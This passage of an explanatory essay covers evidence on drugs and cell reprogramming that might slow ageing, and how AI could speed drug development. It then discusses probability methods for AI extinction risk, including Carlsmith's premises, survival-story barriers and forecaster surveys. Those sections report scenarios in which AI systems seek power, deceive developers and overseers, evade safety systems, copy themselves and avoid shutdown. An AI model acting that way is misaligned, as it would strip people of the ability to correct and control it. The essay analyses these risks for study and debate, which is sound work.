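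Its best-known success is rapamycin, a drug that doctors give to transplant patients to suppress the immune system. Rapamycin blocks mTOR, a protein that prompts cells to grow when food is plentiful. In 2009 the programme reported that the drug lengthened the lives of male and female mice, even when treatment began at about 20 months, roughly equivalent to age 60 in a person. According to *Effect of rapamycin on aging and age-related diseases*, researchers had generally believed that such a late start would make little difference.

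The programme later tripled the dose, and median lifespan rose by 23% in males and 26% in females treated from nine months of age (*Rapamycin-mediated lifespan increase in mice is dose and sex dependent*). *Rapamycin‐mediated mouse lifespan extension* reports that when males began the same dose at 20 months, their median lifespan rose by only 9% to 11%, though three months of the drug worked about as well as taking it for the rest of their lives. At least twelve other groups have studied rapamycin's effect on mouse lifespan, and the review *Bench to bedside* calls it the most reproducible drug of its kind. Even a 26% gain in people, about 20 years, would leave them far short of the 150-year lifespans that Amodei predicts.

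Most drugs do worse. *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* reports that the programme had begun testing 62 of them by 2021, and that about a quarter had some positive effect, mostly in males. A 2025 paper from the programme, *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone*, adds three more that lengthened the lives of males but not females. These differences may mean that the drugs don't slow ageing in general, or that the sexes process them differently. *Longevity, aging and rapamycin* suggests that female mice gain more from rapamycin because the same food gives them higher levels of it in their blood.

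Genes also affect how well a compound works. A sister programme that tests compounds on microscopic worms had tried 77 by the end of 2024. According to *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program*, 27 lengthened life in at least one strain, but only 12 did so reliably across several strains and laboratories. If a compound can help one strain of worm and not another, its effect on mice is an uncertain guide to its effect on people.

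Mice also tend to die of cancer, and rapamycin slows tumour growth, so part of the gain could come from treating that one disease. The 2026 review gives some evidence against this explanation, because life-extending drugs also appear to delay many other signs of ageing.

### Resetting cells to a younger state

A nerve cell and a skin cell contain almost the same DNA, but they use different genes. Chemical marks, together called the epigenome, control which genes each cell uses. *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (Griffin, 2026) explains the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair's argument that ageing is largely a loss of the information in these marks. On this theory, an old nerve cell still has its genes but has lost some of the information that controls which ones it uses. If Sinclair is right, doctors might restore many functions at once by resetting the marks, without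 repairing each kind of damage separately.

In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found that switching on four genes returned adult cells to an embryo-like state, from which they can become any kind of tissue. Doing this inside a living body would be dangerous, because the cells would lose their specialised functions and could form tumours. Partial reprogramming switches the genes on only briefly, to make a nerve cell, for example, younger while it remains a nerve cell. Sinclair's laboratory used three of the four genes, leaving out c-Myc, the one most closely linked to cancer. Griffin reports that this restored vision in mice and then in primates.

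Doctors first gave such a treatment to a person in June 2026, according to Ledford's *World-first* (2026). The treatment, ER-100, comes from Life Biosciences, a company that Sinclair co-founded, and its first patients have glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) reports in *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* that doctors inject the three genes into the eye, and the patient then takes an antibiotic every day for eight weeks to switch them on.

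The company presented its first results in October. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that the treatment appeared safe in three patients and that two of them had early signs of better vision. An independent safety committee then allowed the company to triple the dose for the next group.

Visual field test scores vary from day to day, and patients often improve with practice, so two better results among three people could easily be due to chance or practice. The eye is also a convenient place to begin because it is small and doctors can inject it directly. A treatment to rejuvenate the whole body would have to reach trillions of cells of many types and stop at the right moment in each, since a cell rejuvenated too far might start a tumour. Griffin mentions a pill, SL-100, that may follow ER-100. A pill would be easier to deliver, but it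 would expose far more of the body to any harmful effects.

### What nobody has shown in people

No treatment has yet been shown to slow ageing as a whole in people, though some drugs help particular groups live longer. In a trial of the weight-loss drug semaglutide, people who took it were less likely to die over about 3.3 years, according to FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research*. Everyone in that trial had heart or artery disease and was overweight or obese, so the result doesn't show that the drug would slow ageing in a healthy person. Some people already take rapamycin in the hope of living longer, and researchers are running trials, but the drug suppresses the immune system, so it has to meet a high standard of safety before healthy people should take it for decades.

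Researchers would like to measure the speed of ageing without waiting for people to die. They have developed tests of "biological age" for this purpose, many of which measure chemical marks on DNA. FoundMyFitness summarises one study in which overweight and obese African Americans took vitamin D for 16 weeks and their epigenetic age fell by 1.85 years. Nobody knows whether they will live any longer as a result, because changing a sign of age, such as grey hair, doesn't necessarily slow ageing.

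### From an idea to a medicine

To develop a drug, researchers first choose a target, usually a protein whose activity they hope to change. They design a molecule that acts on it, test the molecule in cells and animals, and then begin trials in people. The figures below for the three trial phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

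| Stage | Question | Usual time | Share that moves on | What AI has changed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, molecule and early animal tests | Is there a promising drug? | 3 to 5 years | Varies | As little as 18 months |
| Phase 1 (20 to 100 people) | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% | More drugs seem to pass |
| Phase 2 (up to several hundred patients) | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | No clear gain |
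| Phase 3 (300 to 3,000 patients) | Is it better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | Too few results to judge |
| Review by regulators | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | About 6 months from acceptance, if fast-tracked | Varies | No clear gain |
| Wide use | Can patients get it? | Often years | Varies | No clear gain |

The whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Fifteen years is longer than the times in the table suggest, partly because companies also need time to plan trials, run further safety tests and find patients. For example, Generate Biomedicines gave the first patient in its large asthma trials an AI-optimised antibody in January 2026, but it doesn't expect to finish recruiting the planned 1,572 patients until the first half of 2028.

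If AI shortens the first stage from 3–5 years to 18 months, it saves 1.5 to 3.5 years. That would make a 15-year project only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast, because the trials would then be the bottleneck.

AI could do more by preventing failures. Multiplying the pass rates for the three phases shows that only about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. If AI made every drug pass phase 1, that number would rise only to between 8 and 10. If it doubled the phase 2 pass rate alone, the number would double. Researchers often discover in phase 2 that they chose the wrong target, and no improvement to the molecule can fix that. An AI that understood human disease well enough to choose better targets would therefore help more than one that only designed molecules faster.

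### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

The drug rentosertib is the best test so far, because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of old age that scars the lungs and that no existing drug can reverse. The target is a protein called TNIK, which a lead investigator says nobody had linked to fibrosis before. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the team went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months, then tested its safety in 78 healthy volunteers. Getting from target to candidate usually takes three to five years, the figure in the table, according to the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

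Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report the first trial of the drug in patients. They randomly assigned 71 people to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients on the drug had an adverse event, depending on the dose, compared with 71% on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that led patients to stop treatment.

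The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo. A change of about 80 ml is large enough to matter to a patient. However, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo), so the drug's true advantage could be much smaller than the averages suggest.

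Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in a phase 3 trial. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the trial will compare the drug with placebo in about 320 patients at 47 centres in China, and that the main results should come in October 2029. Treatment lasts one year, but the trial will take about three years, twice as long as the AI-assisted search for the drug.

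No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval by October 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In its two main trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo. Campbell (2026) reports in *EADV 2026* that psoriasis disappeared completely in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% of those on a rival drug.

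Zasocitinib is weak evidence that AI speeds up drug development, though. Nimbus Therapeutics, the company that found it, combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but biologists already knew the target. Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Amodei argues that medicines with large effects win approval much faster, but about seven years will have passed between the compound's identification in 2020 and the FDA's decision, even though zasocitinib has a large effect that researchers can measure in 16 weeks.

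Some drugs found with AI have failed, including Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial. Bilodeau reports that AI drugs tend to pass phase 1 more often than other drugs, but that this advantage might not last into later phases. This would make sense if AI is currently better at designing safe, predictable molecules than at working out what causes a disease.

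### How long would a trial of longer life take?

A trial of a psoriasis drug can finish in months because patients can see whether their skin has cleared. To prove directly that a drug lengthens life, researchers have to wait until enough people have died for the difference between the two groups to be more than chance would explain. The table shows how many 70-year-old men a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect on deaths, at the usual 5% significance level. It uses the Gompertz formula for American men and assumes that half the volunteers take a placebo.

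| Effect of the drug | Cut in death rate after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Men needed for a 5-year trial | Men needed for a 10-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the death rate by a fifth at every age | 20% | 20% | 20% | About 5,400 | About 2,400 |
| Halves the speed of ageing | 4% | 19% | 35% | About 20,000 | About 2,100 |

A drug that halved the speed of ageing would be one of the greatest advances in medicine, but it would hardly affect deaths in the first year. The treated men would start with the same risk of dying as everyone else, and the gap would grow only as the others aged faster. Real trials would need more people than this, because volunteers tend to be healthier than average and some would stop taking the drug. Trials with younger volunteers would take even longer.

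The non-fiction writer Thomas Ramge, in an extract from his 2025 book *The End of Ageing*, argues that if a therapy that extended human life by 50% existed today, proving it would take at least 50 years. He is right that confirming the full 50% would require following people for decades, but a ten-year trial in older people could show that the therapy reduces deaths.

Researchers could save some time in trials of ageing drugs by counting each participant's first serious illness or death, whichever comes first. A drug that slows ageing should delay heart disease, cancer and dementia together, and the first serious illness usually comes years before death.

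An accepted early measure of whether a treatment slows ageing would save much more time. Regulators already approve some blood-pressure drugs without waiting to see whether patients live longer, because many trials have linked lower blood pressure to fewer strokes and heart attacks. If a blood test could serve the same purpose for ageing, a company might test a treatment in a few hundred people for a year. Researchers could then improve the treatment and test the next version the following year, completing several rounds in the time a single survival trial takes now.

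But someone has to run long trials first, to show that treatments which improve the test results also lengthen life. Skipping those trials can kill patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that more patients died on the drugs than on placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats.

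### Could AI shorten the trials as well?

Optimists expect AI to help at every stage. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz, interviewed by FoundMyFitness, thinks that AI and rapidly improving treatments will help more people stay healthy long enough to benefit from the next generation of therapies. Finding new uses for existing drugs could be quick, since doctors already know much about their safety. *Network-driven discovery of repurposable drugs targeting hallmarks of aging* describes a computer method that looks for drugs acting on groups of genes connected with each hallmark of ageing. When its developers checked it against 11 drugs that had lengthened life in the Interventions Testing Program, the method identified ten, four of them only marginally. However, identifying drugs that researchers already know about is easier than predicting new ones, and a better test will be how many of the method's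 new suggestions work in animals.

Kurzweil hopes that simulated patients will speed up trials. A good model could predict how each volunteer would have fared without treatment, so a trial would need fewer people on placebo. That would reduce the number of volunteers by up to half, but researchers would still have to wait for the remaining ones to age. A simulation meant to replace that wait would face Kelly's objection that checking a model takes as long as real patients take to respond.

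Faster regulation could help too, although review is a small part of the delay. The FDA's fast-track review of zasocitinib takes about six months. Regulators could save more time by changing the evidence they ask for, such as by letting one trial move straight from phase 2 into phase 3 or by accepting an early measure of ageing once it has proved reliable.

A sceptic can answer, as Kelly does, that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Drug companies don't routinely test whether their medicines affect lifespan, even in mice. *A Standardized Protocol for Mouse Longevity Studies in Preclinical Drug Development* reports that the industry has no agreed method for such tests, and that few contractors keep the large colonies of old mice the tests require. *Sex-specific insights into drug-induced lifespan extension and weight loss in mice* counts 373 experiments on 134 compounds in one leading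 database, but notes that several of the most impressive results date from the 1950s to the 1980s and need repeating. Human data are scarcer still, since nobody has followed large groups of people through decades of treatment for ageing. These gaps would matter less if an AI could direct new experiments. With robots and money, those experiments could produce the missing mouse data within several years.

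Drug regulation also slows progress. Ramge points out that American and European regulators don't treat ageing as a disease and don't approve drugs against it, which gives traditional drug companies little direct reason to develop them. Companies can get around this by starting with a single disease of old age, as the makers of ER-100 and rentosertib have done, and offering the drug to more patients if it works. This is practical, but it is slow because each new disease usually requires its own trials.

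Ramge also expects the first therapies to be very expensive, and asks whether people in poorer countries would get them at all. Access will depend on the treatment, since factories can make pills like rapamycin in huge quantities, whereas a gene therapy that specialists must inject would reach people much more slowly. AI could lower the cost of research without lowering the price of treatment, because a company with the only effective drug can charge far more than it costs to make.

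If rentosertib succeeds in 2029, it will show that AI can find a new target and a molecule that works. A single success would not show that AI has improved the odds, because some drugs succeed without it. If AI raised the share of drugs that pass phase 2 from 33% to 50%, about 60 AI-designed drugs would have to complete that phase before researchers had an 80% chance of telling the improvement from luck. To show that AI had shortened the whole development process, those drugs would also have to reach patients several years sooner than comparable earlier drugs.

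There would be good evidence that AI can help treat ageing itself if a treatment it helped to find reduced deaths, or delayed several unrelated diseases at once, in a large controlled trial. If a blood test taken in the first year predicted that benefit, and did the same in trials of other treatments, researchers could begin to rely on the test, and later patients could avoid most of the wait for trial results.

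## How do doubts about separate steps combine into one probability?

A person can find every step of an argument likely and still find its conclusion unlikely. If six premises each have a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is only about 12%. The result also depends on how someone divides the argument into steps, so two people with similar doubts can reach very different numbers.

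### Carlsmith's six numbers

In 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true by 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running total | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | Specialised tools that don't plan may do most jobs as well |
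| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | Training and testing may remove or expose most power-seeking |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 14% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to act in time |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain the damage |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | A future run by AI may turn out well |

The two premises at 40% lower the combined probability the most. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build an AI that would not seek power under any circumstances, but he was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaved well in the situations it would actually face. On disempowerment, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than humanity losing control of its future.

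Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. With low and high guesses for each premise, the combined probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own best estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to above 10%. The AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later adjusted to about 4%.

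If a more worried reader chose 90%, 90%, 70%, 80%, 70% and 95%, the total would be about 30%, six times Carlsmith's figure, although no number rose by more than 30 percentage points. Raising the lowest numbers can increase the total most. In Carlsmith's estimate, raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 80% would double the total, while raising the last premise from 95% to certainty would add only about a quarter of a percentage point.

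Someone who thinks that events since 2021 have confirmed Carlsmith's first two premises, but keeps his probabilities for the other four, would put the risk at about 10%. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt estimated, Carlsmith's 5.4% chance of disempowerment implies a 1.4% chance of extinction.

### Does splitting an argument lower the answer?

Yudkowsky has criticised this kind of calculation as the "multiple stage fallacy". One problem is that people find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises turned out true.

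Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard, four premises each independently have a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Each premise then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying the four together gives 13%. But the chance that all four are true is 33%, the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴. If the first premise is true, AI is probably hard to control, which raises the chance of the second to 75%. The third has an 84% chance if the first two are true, and the fourth an 88% chance if the first three are. Someone who leaves them all at 60% underestimates the risk by more than half.

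Many people are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If they give no step more than 90%, the combined probability is at most about 35% for an argument with ten steps and about 12% for one with twenty, however strong each step is.

Carlsmith tested for this bias by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The test is weak because he had tried to make the two sets of numbers agree, and he doubted that it did much to remove the bias. He gave a better reply in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, arguing that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true. Someone who guesses "20%" for the whole claim may not have noticed that it requires five separate events.

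Another problem is that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his figure as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists misaligned agents as only one of its ten arguments.

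When routes don't overlap, their probabilities can be added together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential outcomes into those that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of power. If the first had a 5% chance and the second 3%, the total would be 8%.

Carlsmith also had reasons to suspect his estimate was too high. The scenario struck him as a very specific way for the future to go, and he thought such visions usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

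### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask instead what could save humanity. They describe four barriers:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too difficult for AI ever to become powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes that powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
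- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity survives if at least one barrier holds, so the chance of doom is the chance that all four fail. If each has a 90% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The table gives the results for five imaginary people.

| Chance that each barrier holds | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
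|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These totals aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, which covers the years to 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. Their "doom" includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes a future in which AI rules while people still run their own private lives.

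They regard the strong optimist's numbers as unreasonable because every barrier faces a serious difficulty. AI progress would have to plateau despite the money and talent companies are putting into it. A lasting ban would need worldwide agreement, although each country would gain by breaking it. AI systems may compete with people for resources and resist attempts to control them. Oversight of extremely powerful systems would have to be almost perfect, and developers would be tempted to give up some safety for more power.

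These difficulties are serious largely because the period is so long. For example, oversight with a 1% chance of failing in each century would have a 26% chance of failing at some point in 3,000 years. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could accept the whole argument and still think the risk in those people's lifetimes is small.

The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, with failed barriers in place of true premises. Adding barriers therefore lowers the probability of doom, just as adding premises does. With eight barriers as weak as the pessimist's, it would be 43% instead of 66%. The barriers can also fail together, since an AI that deceived its developers about its goals might also deceive its overseers.

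One barrier can even weaken another, as when good oversight makes a ban on further research less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety system stops it, so nobody is frightened enough to ban further research. Ten years later, developers release a more powerful AI that gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues recommend being ready to push for a ban if an accident happens, but they don't recommend causing accidents.

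The philosopher Leonard Dung replied that a list of barriers is likely to leave some out. For example, many very powerful AI systems with different goals might stop one another from taking over. People might then survive without controlling any of them, much as no single person has been able to destroy humanity so far. Cappelen and colleagues had treated this case as an unusual kind of oversight of AI.

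Dung proposes using both methods. A list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk because it leaves out some ways to survive, while an argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound because it leaves out some ways to die. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound for the same outcome and period, at least one of their estimates must be wrong. But these are true bounds only if the separate probabilities are right. A person who overestimates several of Carlsmith's premises could get a "lower bound" that is much too high.

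In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound and are happy to add competition among AI systems as a fifth survival story. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but other reasons will rarely keep the friend away. This comparison is generous to their method, because people have plenty of experience with parties and none of living alongside a superintelligence. Even so, adding a fifth survival story with a 20% chance of coming true would lower the pessimist's total only from 66% to 52%.

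### Who has to prove what?

Carlsmith's method suits a sceptic in a debate, who has to cast doubt on only one of the six premises that a defender must support. Cappelen and colleagues want to put the burden on sceptics to name the barrier they expect to save humanity and explain why it would hold. A sceptic who calls the extinction argument speculative may be relying on an equally speculative story about how people will keep control of AI.

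Dung thinks neither side should win by default. That seems right, since a rule about who must speak first in a debate is not evidence about the future. But the choice of argument still affects the estimates of people who have little evidence and assign 50% to each premise or story. They would get a 1.6% risk with Carlsmith's six premises, 12.5% with his three-premise version, and 6.25% with four survival stories. Their evidence is the same in all three cases, so the estimates differ only because the number of questions does.

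CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests avoiding this false precision by giving a lower and an upper probability. If a die has a star on one side and may have stars on three others, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. A decision-maker who sees both numbers, rather than a single figure between them, can tell how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

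### The same arithmetic for longer life

The longevity argument has five steps leading to an average lifespan well over 100 years by 2100. The numbers below only illustrate how likely two people might judge each step to be if the earlier steps succeed.

| Step | Doubter | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI far surpasses people at intellectual work | 90% | 95% |
| Acceleration: medicine advances much faster | 60% | 90% |
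| Treatability: medicine can slow, stop or reverse ageing | 40% | 80% |
| Delivery: treatments reach large numbers of people | 60% | 85% |
| Mortality: death rates fall far enough, for long enough | 30% | 75% |
| **All five** | **4%** | **44%** |

The enthusiast thinks every step is likely and still ends up below 50%. But the steps depend on one another, as they do in the extinction argument. If resetting cells to a younger state worked in every organ, that would make treatability certain and a large fall in death rates much more likely. The doubter's 30% for mortality should already take this into account. The chain also leaves out routes that don't depend on superhuman AI, such as de Grey's original plan.

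Turning the argument around means listing what could keep lives about as short as they are now. AI might stall, experiments might remain slow, ageing might resist treatment, treatments might reach too few people, or death rates might stop falling too soon. If each of these five obstacles had only a 10% chance of preventing radical life extension, given that the earlier ones had not, radical life extension would have a 59% chance. This list omits catastrophes, whether or not AI caused them. Adding catastrophe as a sixth obstacle with the same 10% chance would reduce the overall chance to 53%.

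The two sides of the longevity debate also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. In criticizing the title of Olshansky's study, de Grey places it on doubters, who would have to identify an obstacle, while the study places it on advocates. We can't estimate the probability of a breakthrough from either rule.

Longevity escape velocity requires a longer chain of successes. If each of five rounds of treatment had an independent 80% chance of arriving in time, the chance of all five arriving in time would be only 33%. That figure is probably too low, since researchers who had succeeded three times would have better tools and more money for the fourth attempt.

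### Why informed people still disagree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an experiment that tested whether people disagree about AI risk only because they misunderstand each other. If so, a long discussion should bring them closer together. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 experts who were concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events). The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

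| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes severe harm, on a broader definition, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

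The groups barely converged, even though each could summarise the other's arguments well. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The sample was small, and the concerned experts came through the project's funder and the effective altruism community, so they don't represent AI experts in general.

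In this study, "existential catastrophe" meant only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. Disempowerment that left billions of people living comfortably would not count. A sceptic could therefore accept most of Carlsmith's argument and still give a very low probability.

The researchers identified four main disagreements:

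- how long AI will take to far exceed people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

On the first point, both groups expected AI to outperform people at most economically relevant intellectual work this century. But some sceptics thought a long tail of tasks would still need humans, and that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage. The groups' forecasts for the next 1,000 years were much closer, which suggests they disagree partly about timing. But the longer forecast also covered milder outcomes, such as a 50% fall in population or very low well-being, so the extra time may explain only some of the agreement.

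The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

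These disagreements came from different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants thought of the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics considered a poor way to forecast the future. Better estimates for Carlsmith's premises won't persuade someone who distrusts the whole method.

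Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the same disagreements in public conversation. They used language models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in thousands of pairs. For each pair, the models identified the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

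About 40% of the roots concerned what causes what, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, and 11% values. Facts made up a much larger share, 39%, of the premises in these arguments. The guests of one podcast are not a random sample, and many of the paired speakers never debated each other. But the result agrees with the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, in which people had weeks to uncover any hidden clash of values.

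One pair was the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. They agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Settling the question of gradual progress would resolve four of their other disagreements. Koçak and colleagues summarise the wider debate as one between "design", the view that AI is a product whose makers can foresee and control its behaviour, and "emergence", the view that AI is a process that will surprise them.

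A single belief of this kind can change several of Carlsmith's numbers at once. Someone who expects gradual progress will think that testing catches more faults, that small accidents lead to reforms, and that people can contain a system that starts to seek power. If those views halved the probabilities of premises three, four and five, the total probability would fall to an eighth. Two people's estimates can therefore differ greatly because of one disagreement that they have, in effect, counted three times.

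Evidence that changed the minds of one group in the experiment might also fail to persuade the other. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking.

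## What do experts and forecasters predict?

In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked one panel of experts how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity and what American life expectancy will be in 2100. Their answers fell well short of both human extinction and greatly extended life. Even assuming very rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and expected American life expectancy to reach 95.

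### The panel and its scenarios

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe their panel, known as LEAP, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as much-cited AI researchers, leading economists, contributors to the largest AI models and staff of policy institutes. By late 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The panel pays for accuracy where it can, but it can't do so for forecasts about 2100, because the outcomes won't be known in time.

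Most of the people on the recruitment lists never took part, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight and found that the overall results hardly changed. However, they checked this on questions about AI's abilities and uses, and ties to the movement might matter more on the later question about mass death.

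For many questions, the institute asks panellists to assume a particular level of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student could, but rarely solves a difficult problem in a new way. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days, weeks or months, and develops things like cancer cures tailored to one patient. It can also run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive could, and robots can clean a kitchen and repair its plumbing in any home in the world. A moderate scenario falls between the two.

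The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. When forecasters assume rapid progress, they therefore set aside the dispute over whether AI will become that capable and predict what would happen if it did.

The institute asked experts what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which Murphy and colleagues report as the chances of each scenario. The figures are hard to interpret because, as a critic explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the expected share of panellists who choose rapid progress isn't the probability of rapid progress. Someone who is sure that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case, which only 23% of panellists will call rapid, would answer 23% despite being certain that most panellists will reject the label. The LEAP team corrected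 its description of the question but said the problem did not affect its main findings.

### Catastrophe and longer life, side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the catastrophe forecasts, which come from the survey's ninth round, in May and June 2026. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the health forecasts, which come from the tenth round, in June and July. A catastrophe here means that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.

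| Median expert's forecast | Slow AI progress by 2030 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 (79 now) | 85 years | 95 years |

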